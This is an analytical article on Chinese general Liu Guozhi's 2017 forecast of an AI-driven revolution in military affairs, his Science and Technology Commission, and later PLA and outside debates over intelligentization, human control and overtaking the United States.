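# Liu Guozhi's forecast of an AI-driven revolution in military affairs

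## Liu Guozhi and the commission he directed

In 2017 Liu Guozhi, a Chinese general, forecast that artificial intelligence (AI) would bring a military revolution, meaning a change in technology, organization and ways of fighting deep enough to alter what makes a military strong. He also believed it would give China a chance to overtake stronger militaries.

Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi (刘国治), a physicist, directed the Science and Technology Commission of China's Central Military Commission (CMC) from January 2016 to 2021. The CMC, which Xi Jinping chairs, is the highest command body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, which answer to the Communist Party. Liu made his forecast in March and October 2017, and English readers know it mostly from short translated extracts. The weight those extracts deserve depends partly on his post and on whether he spoke for China's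 military planners or as a scientist arguing for a promising field.

### Mechanization, informatization, intelligentization

The forecast fits within the PLA's division of its modernization into stages. Mechanization equips a force with motorized and armoured equipment such as tanks, trucks, warships and aircraft. Informatization (信息化) builds the force around information technology, networks and sensors, so that one unit can fire at what another has detected. Intelligentization (智能化) is the PLA's term for the next stage, in which AI is part of weapons, command and support. In intelligentized warfare, AI matters as much as information technology does in informatized warfare.

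Analysts disagree about how broadly to define intelligentization. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines it as the use of AI and other advanced technologies for defence. Kim (2026), in *Science and Technology Commission of the CMC*, a study that the lawyer Kim Kyung-jin published independently, defines it more narrowly as a reordering of war in which machines support commanders who have more information than they can absorb. Fitting AI to individual weapons would not be enough to meet Kim's definition. The choice of definition affects any later judgement of Liu, because almost every large military already meets the broad one, while a military would have to change how it makes decisions to meet Kim's.

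The stages also overlap. CSET recounts that in a speech to the party's 19th Congress in October 2017, the year of Liu's forecast, Xi called on the PLA to achieve basic mechanization and make progress toward informatization by 2020. He also urged it to speed up intelligentization, the adoption of AI.

### A microwave physicist in a nuclear institute

Liu was born in Liaoning province in November 1960. He earned a bachelor's degree in 1983, a master's in 1986 and a doctorate in 1992, all at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He worked at the Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology from 1986 to 2002 and became its director. He also commanded the China Nuclear Test Base.

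"Applied physicist" is a safer description of Liu than "nuclear physicist", although he spent much of his career in the nuclear weapons establishment. A conference biography, China Daily's *Liu Guozhi* (2022), calls him an "applied physicist" and credits him with pioneering high-power microwave technology in China. These devices emit intense pulses of radio energy that can disrupt or damage electronics at a distance. The biography lists seven national science and technology awards and mentions no work on nuclear reactions or warheads.

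According to China Daily, his later research turned to complex systems and to terahertz biophysics, the study of how living matter interacts with radiation between microwaves and infrared light. He also proposed hypotheses about the physical mechanisms of biological neural networks, which are networks of nerve cells. Studying these is different from building the artificial neural networks used in machine learning, so the link between his research and AI is easy to overstate. The biography does not describe him as an AI researcher. In 2017 he was a senior physicist and research manager forecasting the effects of a technology outside his own specialism, as people who decide what a military should fund often do.

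The Chinese Academy of Sciences elected him a member in 2009. In December 2010 he became a deputy head of the PLA's General Armaments Department. The Daily Signal's *Chinese Military Announces Major Changes in Organization* (2016) describes the department as the manager of China's military development programmes, including nuclear weapons, space facilities and test ranges. In 2014 he took over the department's science and technology committee. He was also a delegate to three successive party congresses and a deputy to the national legislature. In October 2017 he joined the party's 19th Central Committee, a body of senior officials that each congress elects to serve until the next one.

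### What the commission was for

At the start of 2016 Xi replaced the PLA's four general departments, including General Armaments, with fifteen smaller bodies directly under the CMC. According to the Daily Signal, these were seven departments, five offices, and three commissions for discipline inspection, politics and law, and science and technology.

The reform was meant to end a system in which large military bureaucracies kept information and authority to themselves. Kim illustrates the problem with the first flight of the J-20 stealth fighter in January 2011. When the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, raised the flight in a meeting with President Hu Jintao that day, Hu and the civilian leaders present appeared to be hearing of it for the first time. The reform put the organs that dealt with weapons and science directly under the CMC, leaving fewer layers between them and the top command.

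The reform changed Liu's position more than his work. The General Armaments Department became the CMC's Equipment Development Department, and its science and technology committee became a commission reporting directly to the CMC. Liu, the committee's last director, became the commission's first. The Chinese name, 科学技术委员会, stayed the same, and English sources translate it as both "committee" and "commission". The Central Science and Technology Commission, which dates from 2023, is a separate organ of the party and state.

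The two successors to the General Armaments Department deal with technology at different stages of development. According to Kim, the Equipment Development Department controls weapons development and procurement for all the services, while the Science and Technology Commission is responsible for the strategic management of defence science and for finding military uses for emerging technologies. Under this division, the department would handle a missile approaching production, and the commission would consider whether a new kind of computing deserves military funding.

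To answer such questions, the commission ran plans and programmes for priority fields, each with expert groups of leading scientists, and launched a plan and a fund for frontier technologies. It also took part in military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology, people and money between the civilian and defence sectors. A "rapid response small group" on defence innovation looked for commercial technology that the PLA could use. The Diplomat (2020) also mentions an open house day at the commission, in an article on the PLA's efforts to reinvigorate research, development and acquisition.

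Two of these activities bear on AI and fall within Liu's term. One of the commission's priority fields was "human-machine fusion intelligence", which concerns combining human and machine abilities in a single system, and the rapid response group's interests included new techniques for human-machine interaction. Both are consistent with Liu's expectation that AI would change war. They are evidence of what the commission wanted to encourage, but not of what it funded or whether any of that work reached a military unit. Kim notes that primary sources on the commission's budget, staff and projects are scarce.

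### The comparison with DARPA

Writers in English often describe the commission as China's version of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which the United States founded in 1958 after the Soviet launch of Sputnik. DARPA funds high-risk research by outside teams, and The Diplomat (2017) credits it with an important role in the internet, GPS and stealth technology.

Part of the comparison is sound. Both bodies exist to back technologies before any armed service has a weapon to order, and Chinese planners have studied the American agency closely. Elsa Kania, a US analyst of Chinese defence innovation, told the Financial Times that the PLA "seeks to draw upon Darpa's model to achieve comparable successes", in a remark that appears in The National Interest's *Is China Getting Ready to Create Its Very Own DARPA?*

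Kania's remark, however, was about a different organization. In 2017 Chinese state television described a new steering committee, which would report to the CMC and work alongside the Science and Technology Commission, then a year old. The Diplomat described this new committee as modelled on DARPA. If China was still adding a DARPA-like agency in 2017, the commission Liu already ran is unlikely to have been a full equivalent of DARPA.

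The two also differ in function. DARPA is a research funder within the US Defense Department, while Liu's commission had both a fund and the wider job of steering defence science for the top command. Kim, who repeats the comparison, adds that the two "cannot be treated as equivalents". DARPA is known for inventions that outsiders can name, but no comparable public list exists for the commission. The label "China's DARPA" gives newcomers a rough idea of the commission's position, but it may suggest a record of achievement that nobody outside the PLA can check.

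### How far the office reached

Liu reported directly to the CMC rather than through a general department, and his commission could convene leading scientists and fund research in a field. From October 2017 he also sat on the Central Committee. Readers can reasonably treat his remarks as the considered view of someone whose job was to advise on this subject.

Liu's access did not give him control. He had no seat on the CMC, and the Equipment Development Department held the power to buy weapons. Cheung (2023), in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, described the long-range strategy and construction plans that guide China's weapons development and noted that both are classified. Outside readers therefore cannot compare drafts or check whether a passage on AI originated with Liu's commission.

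Liu spoke about AI and war in March 2017, seven months before Xi called for faster intelligentization. His advice may have contributed to that call, but it is just as possible that he was expressing a view more senior people had already reached, since generals in his position seldom publicly oppose the direction of policy. His remarks are good evidence of what the PLA's science leadership thought in 2017, but only weak evidence that he originated the policy.

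### After Liu

Liu left the commission in 2021, and by December 2022 he was a research fellow at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, according to China Daily. His successor was Zhao Xiaozhe, a naval officer who had been a deputy director of the commission since June 2018. Zhao specialised in engineering command-and-control information systems, through which commanders receive reports and issue orders. That field is much closer to the military uses of AI than Liu's field, microwave physics.

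On 18 August 2026 the Chinese business outlet Caixin reported that Liu and Zhao no longer appeared on the membership lists of China's two national academies. Its Chinese-language report, *中国工程院撤下军委科技委原主任、海军中将赵晓哲院士简历* (2026), said that the Chinese Academy of Engineering had recently taken down Zhao's name and profile, and that Liu's name was also gone from the list of academicians. It gave no reason for either removal. The English version, Caixin Global's *Ex-Directors of China’s Military Tech Commission Lose Elite Academic Titles* (2026), said that the removals had come "without an official announcement".

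An official statement on Zhao's case followed when the party's Central Committee ended a four-day meeting on 29 October 2026. It appeared in English as Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026). The full Chinese text, in TMTPost's *中国共产党第二十届中央委员会第五次全体会议公报* (2026), names Zhao among 16 people on whom the CMC had submitted reports of serious violations of discipline and law. The meeting confirmed an earlier decision by the Politburo, the party's inner leadership, to expel all 16 from the party. The text gives no details of what Zhao did. Radio Free Asia's *五中全会公布处分大批军工领导* (2026) calls him a deputy director of the commission, while Caixin calls him its former director.

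The same purge has emptied much of the CMC, to which the commission reports. In July 2026 Xi promoted two officers to general, and Michigan Public's *China's military promotes 2 new generals after anti-corruption purge thins ranks* (2026) suggested they might fill vacancies on the seven-member body. At the end of October, however, Lin Ying-yu, a strategic studies scholar at Tamkang University in Taiwan, told Radio Free Asia that Zhang Shengmin, whose field is discipline inspection rather than operations, was still the only officer on it.

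Liu's situation is much less clear than Zhao's. Caixin reported only that Liu's entry is gone from the academy's list, which is not evidence of an offence. The October communiqué does not mention him, but he was unlikely to be listed, since the military officers it names belonged to the Central Committee elected in 2022 and Liu had served only on the previous one. His absence is therefore no sign that he has been cleared.

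## How Liu expected AI to change war

Liu made his forecast on 7 March 2017, as a delegate to the annual session of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. China Military Online, the PLA's news site, published his remarks under the headline 人大代表刘国治：人工智能将加速军事变革进程 ("National People's Congress delegate Liu Guozhi: AI will accelerate the process of military transformation"). He expected AI to change how units are organized, how they fight, what equipment they use and how a military builds its fighting ability. He believed these changes together would lead to a military revolution.

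Liu was applying to war a subject that civilian leaders and businesspeople were already promoting at that session. Premier Li Keqiang had just included AI in the government's annual work report for the first time (Kania, *Battlefield Singularity*, 2017). On 6 March another delegate, Lei Jun, the founder of the phone maker Xiaomi, called for national planning on AI and pointed to the success of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program (Liu Zheng, *NPC deputy calls for national strategy to develop AI*, China Daily, 2017). Six days later Xi told the PLA's delegates that scientific and technological innovation was the key to upgrading the military (Xinhua, *Xi underlines innovation in military upgrading*, 2017).

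### The wording of the statement

Some English-language writing credits the statement to PLA Daily, the military's newspaper, but there is little evidence that it appeared in print. Kania cited the same web page twice in 2017, as PLA Daily in *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare* (2017) and as China Military Online in the later report. Neither citation gives a page number or a print edition. The page's address places it in the site's special-topics section, and the site kept its digital copies of the newspaper elsewhere. The statement may have run in both places, but crediting China Military Online is safer.

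Kania directly quotes only a few of Liu's phrases. He says that the world is "on the eve of a new scientific and technological revolution", that it is "entering the era of intelligentization", and that "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" Kania paraphrases the list of four changes. The prediction itself appears as a quotation at the head of a chapter: "Artificial intelligence…will lead to a profound military revolution…". Either ellipsis may have replaced a qualification, so we can't tell from the English how confident Liu was.

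Kania's paraphrase includes "military units' programming" among the things AI would change, which sounds like a reference to software. The wording probably comes from a confusion between two Chinese words pronounced *biānchéng*: 编程, computer programming, and 编成, the composition of a force. Force composition fits much better beside equipment and styles of operation, and PLA writers regularly discuss it alongside them. It is therefore fairly safe to infer that the item refers to how units are organized.

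### Four changes and one example

Liu reasoned that rapid advances in AI and its applications open an era of intelligentization, and that a military entering this era has to change its organization, operations, equipment and combat power generation (战斗力生成), the PLA's term for how a military turns people, weapons and training into fighting ability. In his view, fundamental changes in all four amount to a revolution in military affairs.

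An example, which is not Liu's, can show how the changes depend on one another. Suppose an army replaces a few crewed reconnaissance aircraft with a hundred cheap drones that can recognise vehicles, share what they detect and divide a search area among themselves.

The most visible difference is in the equipment. Commanders avoid risking a crewed aircraft because it is expensive and its crew is hard to replace. Losing one drone from a group matters little, because most of the group's value is in the software and radio links that connect the drones.

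A crew that spots a vehicle usually reports it and waits for orders. Within seconds, some of the drones could follow the vehicle and approach it from several directions while others covered the gap in the search. If the enemy shot down ten drones, the rest would divide up their work.

No pilot can steer a hundred aircraft, so the army would also have to reorganize. One operator might set the area and the task, then supervise the whole group. The unit would need fewer pilots and more people to maintain software, communications and data. The army would also have to decide whether the drones belong to a front-line company or a higher headquarters, which can be harder to settle than any technical question.

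Finally, the pace at which the army grew stronger would come to depend on its data, computing power and factories. Training aircrews and building aircraft take years, but engineers could use recordings from each mission to retrain the drones' recognition software and then send the improved version to every drone.

An army that bought drones but kept its old chain of reporting, career structure and training cycle would have made only one of the four changes. Liu's claim is still hard to refute, because the translated extracts contain no date by which the revolution should arrive and no measure of how deep the changes must go.

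### What was already current in the PLA

Little in the forecast was new to Chinese military readers. In 2015 Major General Wang Kebin, who had directed informatization in the PLA's General Staff Department, divided China's "information revolution" into three stages: digital, networked and intelligent. Forces first put information into digital form, then connect their systems, then use machines to make sense of the data. The last stage addresses a problem that the earlier ones create. Kania notes that informatization had left the PLA with more data than it could process well. Wang treated intelligentization as part of the information revolution. Liu's phrase about a new era suggests a sharper break between the two, although he may not have intended one.

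American planning was a second influence. The Third Offset was a US Defense Department strategy for regaining a military advantage over major rivals, with a focus on AI, robotics, autonomous systems and big data. PLA researchers followed it closely and drew on it to judge which applications mattered. It also made them more afraid of falling a generation behind, as the PLA had when the United States built its forces around information technology. In January 2016 Pang Hongliang, a professor at the PLA's National Defense University, published an article in PLA Daily headed "The Intelligentization Military Revolution Starts to Dawn". Pang had been writing on the subject since the early 2000s, and his article paired AI with "military revolution" more than a year before Liu did.

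AlphaGo then defeated the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go in March 2016. The journal *China Military Science* summarised a workshop on the match that brought together scholars from the PLA's leading academies. Kania's June article describes the PLA's thinking on AI as "deeply informed not by war but rather a game". Many Chinese strategists thought Go required the kind of planning that commanders do, and concluded that machines could take a large part in military decisions. The match was good evidence that machines could out-plan people in a contest where both sides see the whole board and obey fixed rules. It was much weaker evidence about war, where each side hides its forces and tries to mislead the other.

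The match still changed the tone of PLA writing. Within days, Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College published an article on how AI was "disruptively" changing the rules of the game, a year before Liu's line about disrupting or being disrupted. In August 2016, the CMC's Joint Staff Department, which helps run operations, called for using AI in the PLA's joint command system. Six weeks before Liu spoke, PLA Daily published "Artificial Intelligence Opens the Door to Intelligentized Warfare", by Zhu Qichao and two colleagues.

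Liu's contribution was to compress these ideas into a short claim and give it the backing of his office.

### From forecast to official language

The idea quickly entered policy. Zhu returned to it in *AI and the next revolution in military defense* (2017), written for China Daily a week after AlphaGo beat China's top player, Ke Jie. He expected AI to be central to the next technological revolution and also asked how to manage the dangers of its misuse in defence. In July 2017 the government's national AI plan listed command decisions, defence equipment and "military deduction", which seems to cover wargaming and simulation, as uses for AI. In October Xi called for faster intelligentization, which made it a top-level instruction.

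In 2018 the organisers of the Xiangshan Forum, China's main international defence conference, put AI and the changing form of war on the agenda for the first time, Huanqiu (环球网, 2018) reported. In its defence white paper of July 2019, the Chinese government was more cautious than Liu. It described war as moving faster toward its informatized form, while intelligentized war, the next stage, was 初现端倪, "showing its first signs".

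Seven years later, a PLA Daily commentary of 1 October 2026, *军规先于算法* ("Military rules before algorithms"), used the same four characters to describe intelligentized war as showing its first signs. Chinese official writing reuses set phrases, so the repetition does not prove that nothing had changed. But if the PLA had believed the revolution had arrived, it would have had good reason to update the wording.

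Liu's list has also lasted. In *智能化技术赋能军事理论转化运用*, published in PLA Daily on 17 November, Li Shuwu (2026) wrote that intelligent technology was reshaping the inner workings of war, the organization of fighting forces and the way they generate combat power. The last two match items on Liu's list almost exactly. Li's proposals, however, are for using AI to map military theory, test it in simulations and keep it up to date. Articles like this are evidence that Liu's view became orthodox, but only weak evidence that it was correct.

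### A new kind of war or a better version of the old one

Jia Zifang and Wang Dong, two Chinese civilian scholars, accepted much of what Liu described but drew a different conclusion. Their 2020 paper, *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, examined AI's effects on an informatized force at three levels. They argued that AI makes individual units more capable and unmanned ones cheaper. It also lets units form decentralized networks that change shape as needed, making the force more effective, flexible and hard to destroy. Finally, it speeds up the cycle in which a force observes, orients itself, decides and acts, known as the Boyd cycle after US Air Force colonel John Boyd.

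These levels correspond closely to Liu's equipment, organization and operations, but Jia and Wang expected a more modest change than those who were forecasting a revolution. They described the result as "informatized war based on intelligent units", in which the side with better information and faster decisions still wins, and AI helps it do so. They also expected AI to strengthen conventional deterrence between great powers without upsetting the nuclear balance.

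Their conclusion depends partly on how they understood AI. They described current AI as various applications of neural networks, and essentially as a tool that processes data according to definite rules. If that is right, AI is another component of an informatized force, like sensors and radios. Zhang Shuangxi, a researcher at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, rejects the premise. In a PLA Daily interview, *走好中国特色人工智能创新发展之路* (2026), Zhang described a leap from "rapid transmission" to "autonomous cognition". Older systems, Zhang said, could only store and transmit information while people did the analysis. Early computers, for example, stored weather data, and researchers worked out the forecast by hand. Zhang contrasted these with systems that can perceive, decide and act without help.

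AI has advanced a great deal since 2020, and describing it as a rule-following tool is now outdated. But the interview was meant to celebrate Chinese science, and Zhang offered no battlefield evidence. A system that decides for itself can also still serve the old aim of knowing more and acting sooner than the enemy. The stronger part of Jia and Wang's argument, that more capable AI does not automatically change what wins wars, therefore still holds.

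Wang Huaimin, a computer scientist at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, takes a position between the two in *Intrinsic logic of integrated development of mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization* (2024). Wang argues that each stage produces the technology that later overcomes its limits. The mechanized age produced the computer, which opened the information age, and the information age produced AI. On this account, AI develops out of earlier technology but its effects are still disruptive. That is plausible as history, but it does not explain how a planner could recognise when the disruption has happened.

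Liu and his critics disagree partly about how much change counts as a revolution. If faster decisions, cheaper unmanned weapons and looser networks are enough, they can agree on the facts and differ only on the word "revolution". If a revolution requires a new basis for military strength, as Liu's phrase about combat power generation implies, the claim needs evidence that data, software and computing have begun to outweigh the older sources of strength. The larger claim depends most on this fourth change, which has no counterpart in Jia and Wang's three levels.

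### Whether the PLA expects too much

Takagi (2025), a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, raises a more practical doubt in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* Takagi describes intelligentization as the focus of China's recent military reforms. That focus carries considerable risk, because a military that reorganizes around a technology has less to fall back on if the technology performs worse than expected.

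In September 2017 Li Renbo and Huang Jin published "Cool Thinking on Hot Artificial Intelligence". Kania cites it as a sign that some in the PLA knew AI was not "all powerful" and wanted to choose its uses according to military need. CSET's study of Chinese-language journal articles later found that many Chinese defence experts worried about using unreliable AI in a major war. They feared that it could cause escalation, kill civilians or lead Chinese weapons to attack Chinese forces.

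PLA Daily has published both sides of a disagreement about how technology changes war. *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026), published on 24 October, opens with Friedrich Engels's remark that technical advances, once armies use them, change the way they fight "almost forcibly", often against their commanders' will. This is close to Liu's account, in which AI arrives and military change follows. Three weeks earlier, however, the commentary on military rules and algorithms had warned that a technical advantage does not turn into combat power by itself. It argued that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war through organization, tactics and command. If that history is a guide, the PLA has to carry out Liu's four changes itself, and it could fail at any of them even with excellent technology.

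Outside assessments of the PLA's progress have been restrained. The Taiwanese analyst Hsieh Yu-lin judged in *共軍對智能化戰爭之認知與啟示* (2020) that the PLA was still at an early stage of observing, exploring and testing. Chai and Hsieh concluded in *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization* (2024) that US technology controls and other obstacles would keep China behind the United States in military AI in the short term, but that the PLA could compensate by concentrating on particular kinds of operation or combining existing equipment in new ways. Their finding of slow progress carries some weight because Taiwanese analysts have good reason to watch for a Chinese breakthrough, though the PLA could still be changing quickly while behind the United States.

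The best support for Liu's forecast comes from recent wars in which China did not fight. At the Xiangshan Forum in September 2025, Zhu Qichao told Guo Yuandan (2025), in *人工智能成北京香山论坛热点议题*, that the heavy use of drones in recent conflicts was profoundly changing the costs of fighting and how wars are won. He expected the AI revolution to spread to every domain, from land and sea to cyberspace and human cognition. A cheap drone can indeed destroy a vehicle worth many times its price. But people steer many of these drones by hand, so their success does not by itself show that AI is effective. It does show that equipment and tactics, which make up about half of Liu's list, can change fast.

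### Who gives the order

Liu's forecast leaves open how much authority would pass from commanders to machines. Chinese officials have since insisted that people must stay in charge. In its submission to the United Nations on military AI, made under a 2024 General Assembly resolution, the Chinese government said that humans always bear final responsibility and must control the relevant weapon systems. On 11 March 2026, Jiang Bin, speaking for the defence ministry, warned in *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* (2026) against letting AI influence decisions about war too heavily or giving algorithms power over life and death.

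Jiang was answering a question about American use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran, and the UN paper was addressed to other governments, so both had a diplomatic purpose. But the principle had already appeared in writing for a Chinese audience. Hsieh Yu-lin cites a Chinese article from November 2017, months after Liu's statement, whose title calls for military AI to emphasise the role of people.

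It conflicts with another strand of PLA thought. Writers such as Chen Hanghui expected combat to reach a "singularity", when events move too fast for humans to follow. A commander who insists on approving each action would then slow the whole force. Kania adds in the June article that senior PLA officers tend to keep decisions at high levels and sometimes bypass intermediate headquarters to direct small units themselves. Such leaders might trust software more than their subordinates, and could then keep "human control" for themselves while removing most of the humans below them.

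If the commander has to approve every strike, the group of drones can attack no faster than one person can judge targets, and it loses much of its speed advantage. A commander who approves only the mission leaves the choice of targets to software. The Chinese government's promise of human control over weapons is compatible with either arrangement.

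## Why Liu saw a chance for China to overtake

A military revolution could weaken China as easily as strengthen it. Liu presented it as an opportunity in a second statement, dated 22 October 2017, four days after Xi's congress speech. The web portal Sina published the statement, crediting CCTV News. The headline, 刘国治中将：军事智能化发展是我军弯道超车的战略机遇, calls military intelligentization a "strategic opportunity" for the PLA to overtake on the bend.

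English readers know little of the text below that headline. CSET quotes Liu as calling intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to "overtake [competitors] on the curve". CSET added the word "competitors", and the headline does not name any either. Liu probably had the United States in mind, because according to Kania, the PLA regards the US military as a "powerful adversary" (强敌) and measures itself against it.

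### Where the "disrupt" line comes from

Liu said "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" before his October statement. Kania quoted the line in the June article, four months before that statement appeared. Kania's November 2017 report cites the line in endnote 68, which reads "Ibid." and refers to endnote 67, Liu's statement of 7 March.

The November report also quotes what Liu said just before the warning. He urges his side to "seize the opportunity to change paradigms", and Kania prints the Chinese expression, 弯道超车 (literally "overtaking on a bend"), beside the translation. The October headline uses the same four characters. Liu was therefore talking about overtaking as early as March, months before Xi told the congress that the PLA should speed up intelligentization.

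### What the metaphor assumes

弯道超车 means overtaking another car on a bend. On a straight road, the car with the stronger engine stays in front, but on a bend every driver has to slow down, and one who takes the inside line can pass a faster car. In military terms, the bend is a change in what wins wars. The straight road is a period when rivals improve at the same kind of war, so the country that started earlier and spent more keeps its lead.

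China would benefit from such a change only if AI made America's existing strengths less valuable and China were close enough behind the United States to overtake it. The PLA would also need a way to bring civilian AI into its own units, and moving early would have to be safer than waiting.

Only the last of these assumptions appears in Liu's translated words, in the line about disruption. The rest come mainly from Kania's account of what PLA thinkers believed in 2017. Liu may well have mentioned civilian technology too, because the June article cites both his March statement and a Global Times article by An Weiping for the aim of "shared construction, shared enjoyment, and shared use" of advances in AI, though the phrase could come from either text.

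Kania thought this thinking might mark a change in Chinese strategy. Since the 1990s the PLA had concentrated on "trump card" weapons (杀手锏), which target weak points in the networks that connect American forces. A country can use such weapons while accepting that its technology is inferior. Overtaking is more ambitious, because it means competing in technologies where the United States has no decisive lead and may never gain one.

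### Whether AI devalues American strengths

Some American strengths look vulnerable. Kania suggests that the PLA might send swarms of drones to overwhelm the defences of US aircraft carriers. If that worked, the navy that had invested the most money and training in carriers would lose the most. An established force can also find its older equipment hard to adapt. Chinese scholars in CSET's study wrote that the US military had put off expanding its unmanned forces while it tried to get existing systems to work together.

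A latecomer could avoid that problem by building everything to common standards from the start. The same Chinese writings, however, describe the PLA's own systems as developing in "scattered and chaotic conditions".

Other American strengths become more useful with AI. A drone swarm needs good sensors and fast, secure radio links, which were developed during informatization, the stage in which the PLA fell behind. The vice chairman of a Chinese sensor industry alliance wrote that domestic sensors were still well below the best foreign ones. Other writers in the study complained that data links were fragile, easy to jam and too slow for drone video. These weaknesses matter more for a swarm, whose drones have to exchange data constantly, than for an ordinary drone, which only has to stay in touch with its operator.

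An earlier revolution in military affairs shows that recognising one early, as Liu tried to do, is not enough to win it. Kania wrote in her June article that the Soviet Union was first to see how information technology would transform war. Soviet thinkers developed the idea of the reconnaissance-strike complex, which links the sensors that find targets to the weapons that hit them. But the United States, which had better technology, was the country that built its forces around the idea. Kania argued that China was better placed than the Soviet Union because it had the necessary technology as well as the ideas.

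### How close behind China was

In 2017 the evidence was mixed. Kania reports that since 2014 China had published more research than the United States on deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, and that Chinese teams dominated ImageNet, a leading image-recognition contest, in 2016 and 2017. But according to LinkedIn data for early 2017, 850,000 people worked in AI in the United States and 50,000 in China. LinkedIn probably undercounts Chinese workers, though hardly by enough to close the gap. China also lagged in the specialised chips that AI needs.

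CSET's study, by Sam Bresnick, shows how Chinese specialists judged the situation a few years later. Bresnick read 130 Chinese-language journal articles on military AI published from 2020 to 2022 and focused on 59 that discussed obstacles to developing or using it. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of the 59, people in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. Most of the remaining 11 gave no author affiliation.

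These specialists generally shared Liu's hope. They thought the PLA could overtake the US military if it developed and used AI quickly and effectively. Most also believed the United States was ahead. Researchers at a Tsinghua University laboratory called Chinese military AI "still in its infancy", which Bresnick suspects is an overstatement. American experts increasingly worried that China had overtaken the United States. Each side may have judged itself by problems it knew well and its rival by what the rival chose to publicise.

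Bresnick picked the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, so they are good evidence of which problems worried Chinese specialists, but not of how widespread the worry was. He also treated recommendations for improvement as signs of weakness, because openly criticising the PLA can damage a career. That is sensible, but an author can recommend improving something that already works.

Some of the articles' technical judgements are also out of date. The articles described AI as unable to reason beyond mathematical calculation, which is no longer true. Their complaints about equipment may have stayed accurate for longer, because better models do not by themselves fix a weak sensor or a jammed radio link.

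Since then, Chinese military researchers have become more confident in public. Zhang Shuangxi, the Academy of Military Science researcher, said in July 2026 that China was level with the world's best in AI and ahead in some fields. Zhang added that China's total computing power was among the largest in the world.

Computing power matters because developers need huge numbers of chips to train the most capable models. But a country can have the second-most computing power in the world and still be far behind the leader. Some authors whose articles CSET studied saw a lack of computing power as a weakness in how China combines data from different sensors, and a few wrote that the country needed to develop its own semiconductor hardware. Most of the articles came out before October 2022, when the United States imposed export controls on semiconductors.

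A chip shortage affects some military uses of AI more than others. Software that recognises vehicles can run on a small chip inside a drone. A system that helps commanders plan a campaign might need one of the most capable models, so a shortage would hurt China more there.

Chai and Hsieh, writing for Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research (INDSR), argued that the PLA can offset the effect of American technology controls in selected kinds of operation. If so, China might not have to catch up everywhere. A force that trails the United States overall could still gain an advantage in a war close to its own coast. They also warned that China's military modernization was a growing challenge for Taiwan and the region. Such an advantage would be a smaller achievement than Liu's metaphor suggests, but it might matter more to China's neighbours.

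### Getting civilian AI into the forces

In 2017 China's internet companies seemed to offer the PLA a shortcut. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent had made rapid progress in AI and held the large datasets needed to train it. Xi headed a new commission on military-civil fusion, and a joint institute for robotics and unmanned systems had opened with PLA support in late 2016. But Kania also saw bureaucratic obstacles, and doubted whether the PLA could gather and share enough data about its own forces and those of potential enemies.

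Chinese specialists later had the same doubt. In a paper included in CSET's study, experts at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the military still recorded some data on paper and seldom digitized it. Others pointed out that China had not fought a war for more than four decades. Its exercises are smaller and less intense than combat, so a system trained on them could fail in a real battle. Even combat data can be hard to label correctly, because the enemy is trying to deceive.

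A company can sell the PLA software, engineers and methods for learning from small amounts of data, but not records of Chinese forces in a modern war, because none exist. The United States has been gaining experience of modern war. The journalist who questioned Jiang Bin in March 2026 described American forces as using AI tools extensively against Venezuela and Iran.

Units also have to change how they work once they receive civilian technology. In *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先* ("Striving to be first on the intelligentization track"), a PLA Daily commentary of 25 November 2026, Zhang Xicheng (2026) complained that some units had received new equipment but still planned and commanded by old habits. Zhang warned that advanced equipment without shared data and trained people would be no more than 科技摆件, "technological ornaments".

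The commentary gives no figures, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, concluded that no one can accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its current forces. The public evidence doesn't show whether China has already overtaken the United States in military AI.

### An opportunity without a deadline

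Liu's warning about being disrupted made the opportunity sound urgent. It drew on the PLA's fear of another "generational gap". Kania's source for that fear is the workshop on AlphaGo, not Liu. Kania writes that the PLA even worried about a "technological surprise attack".

That fear is a good reason to keep up with the United States, but a weaker reason to try to get ahead, because a military can let a rival make the early mistakes and then copy what works. Liu excludes this option in his line about disruption. He may have been right to do so, since waiting two or three years puts a follower much further behind when the technology is improving quickly.

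Liu gives no time limit in the translated extracts, so calling the opportunity a "narrow window" adds to what he said. "Rare" suggests that the chance might not come again, and "strategic opportunity" resembles the "major strategic opportunity" in the government's AI plan of July 2017. In December 2024, Chai and Hsieh used their own phrase, "window of opportunity" (機會之窗), for China's chance to reduce an existing generational gap with the United States.

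PLA writers still use Liu's metaphor, now with more urgency. Nine years after Liu's statement, Zhang Xicheng compared preparing for intelligentized war to a quiz question that goes to whoever answers first, and warned that a military even half a beat slow would hardly get another chance to overtake on the bend. He apparently thought the opportunity was still open. Because this part of the forecast has no deadline, supporters can always say that the opportunity remains, which makes it hard to test.

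### The dangers of hurrying

The only danger Liu mentions in the extracts is falling behind. The analysts who translated him were mainly interested in competition with the United States, so they may have left out remarks about accidents, escalation or loss of control. The few phrases they quoted do not show that he dismissed these risks.

Other Chinese specialists discussed the risks of AI at length. Most of those cited in CSET's study thought that AI and other new technologies could make great-power relations less stable by encouraging pre-emptive strikes and arms races and by making escalation harder to control. Some worried about terrorists obtaining AI-enabled weapons, or about unexplainable algorithms in nuclear early-warning systems. The specialists often called AI a "double-edged sword". However, the study's search terms included "deterrence" and "strategic stability", so its sample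 was likely to include authors with such worries.

Even these authors appeared to favour building the weapons, which they saw as the PLA's best chance of winning a future war. But many said that China lacked good standards for testing AI systems, and proper testing takes time. A commander who believes the slower side will be disrupted has a reason to cut testing short. If American commanders believe the same, both militaries could put unreliable systems into service because each fears the other will do so first.

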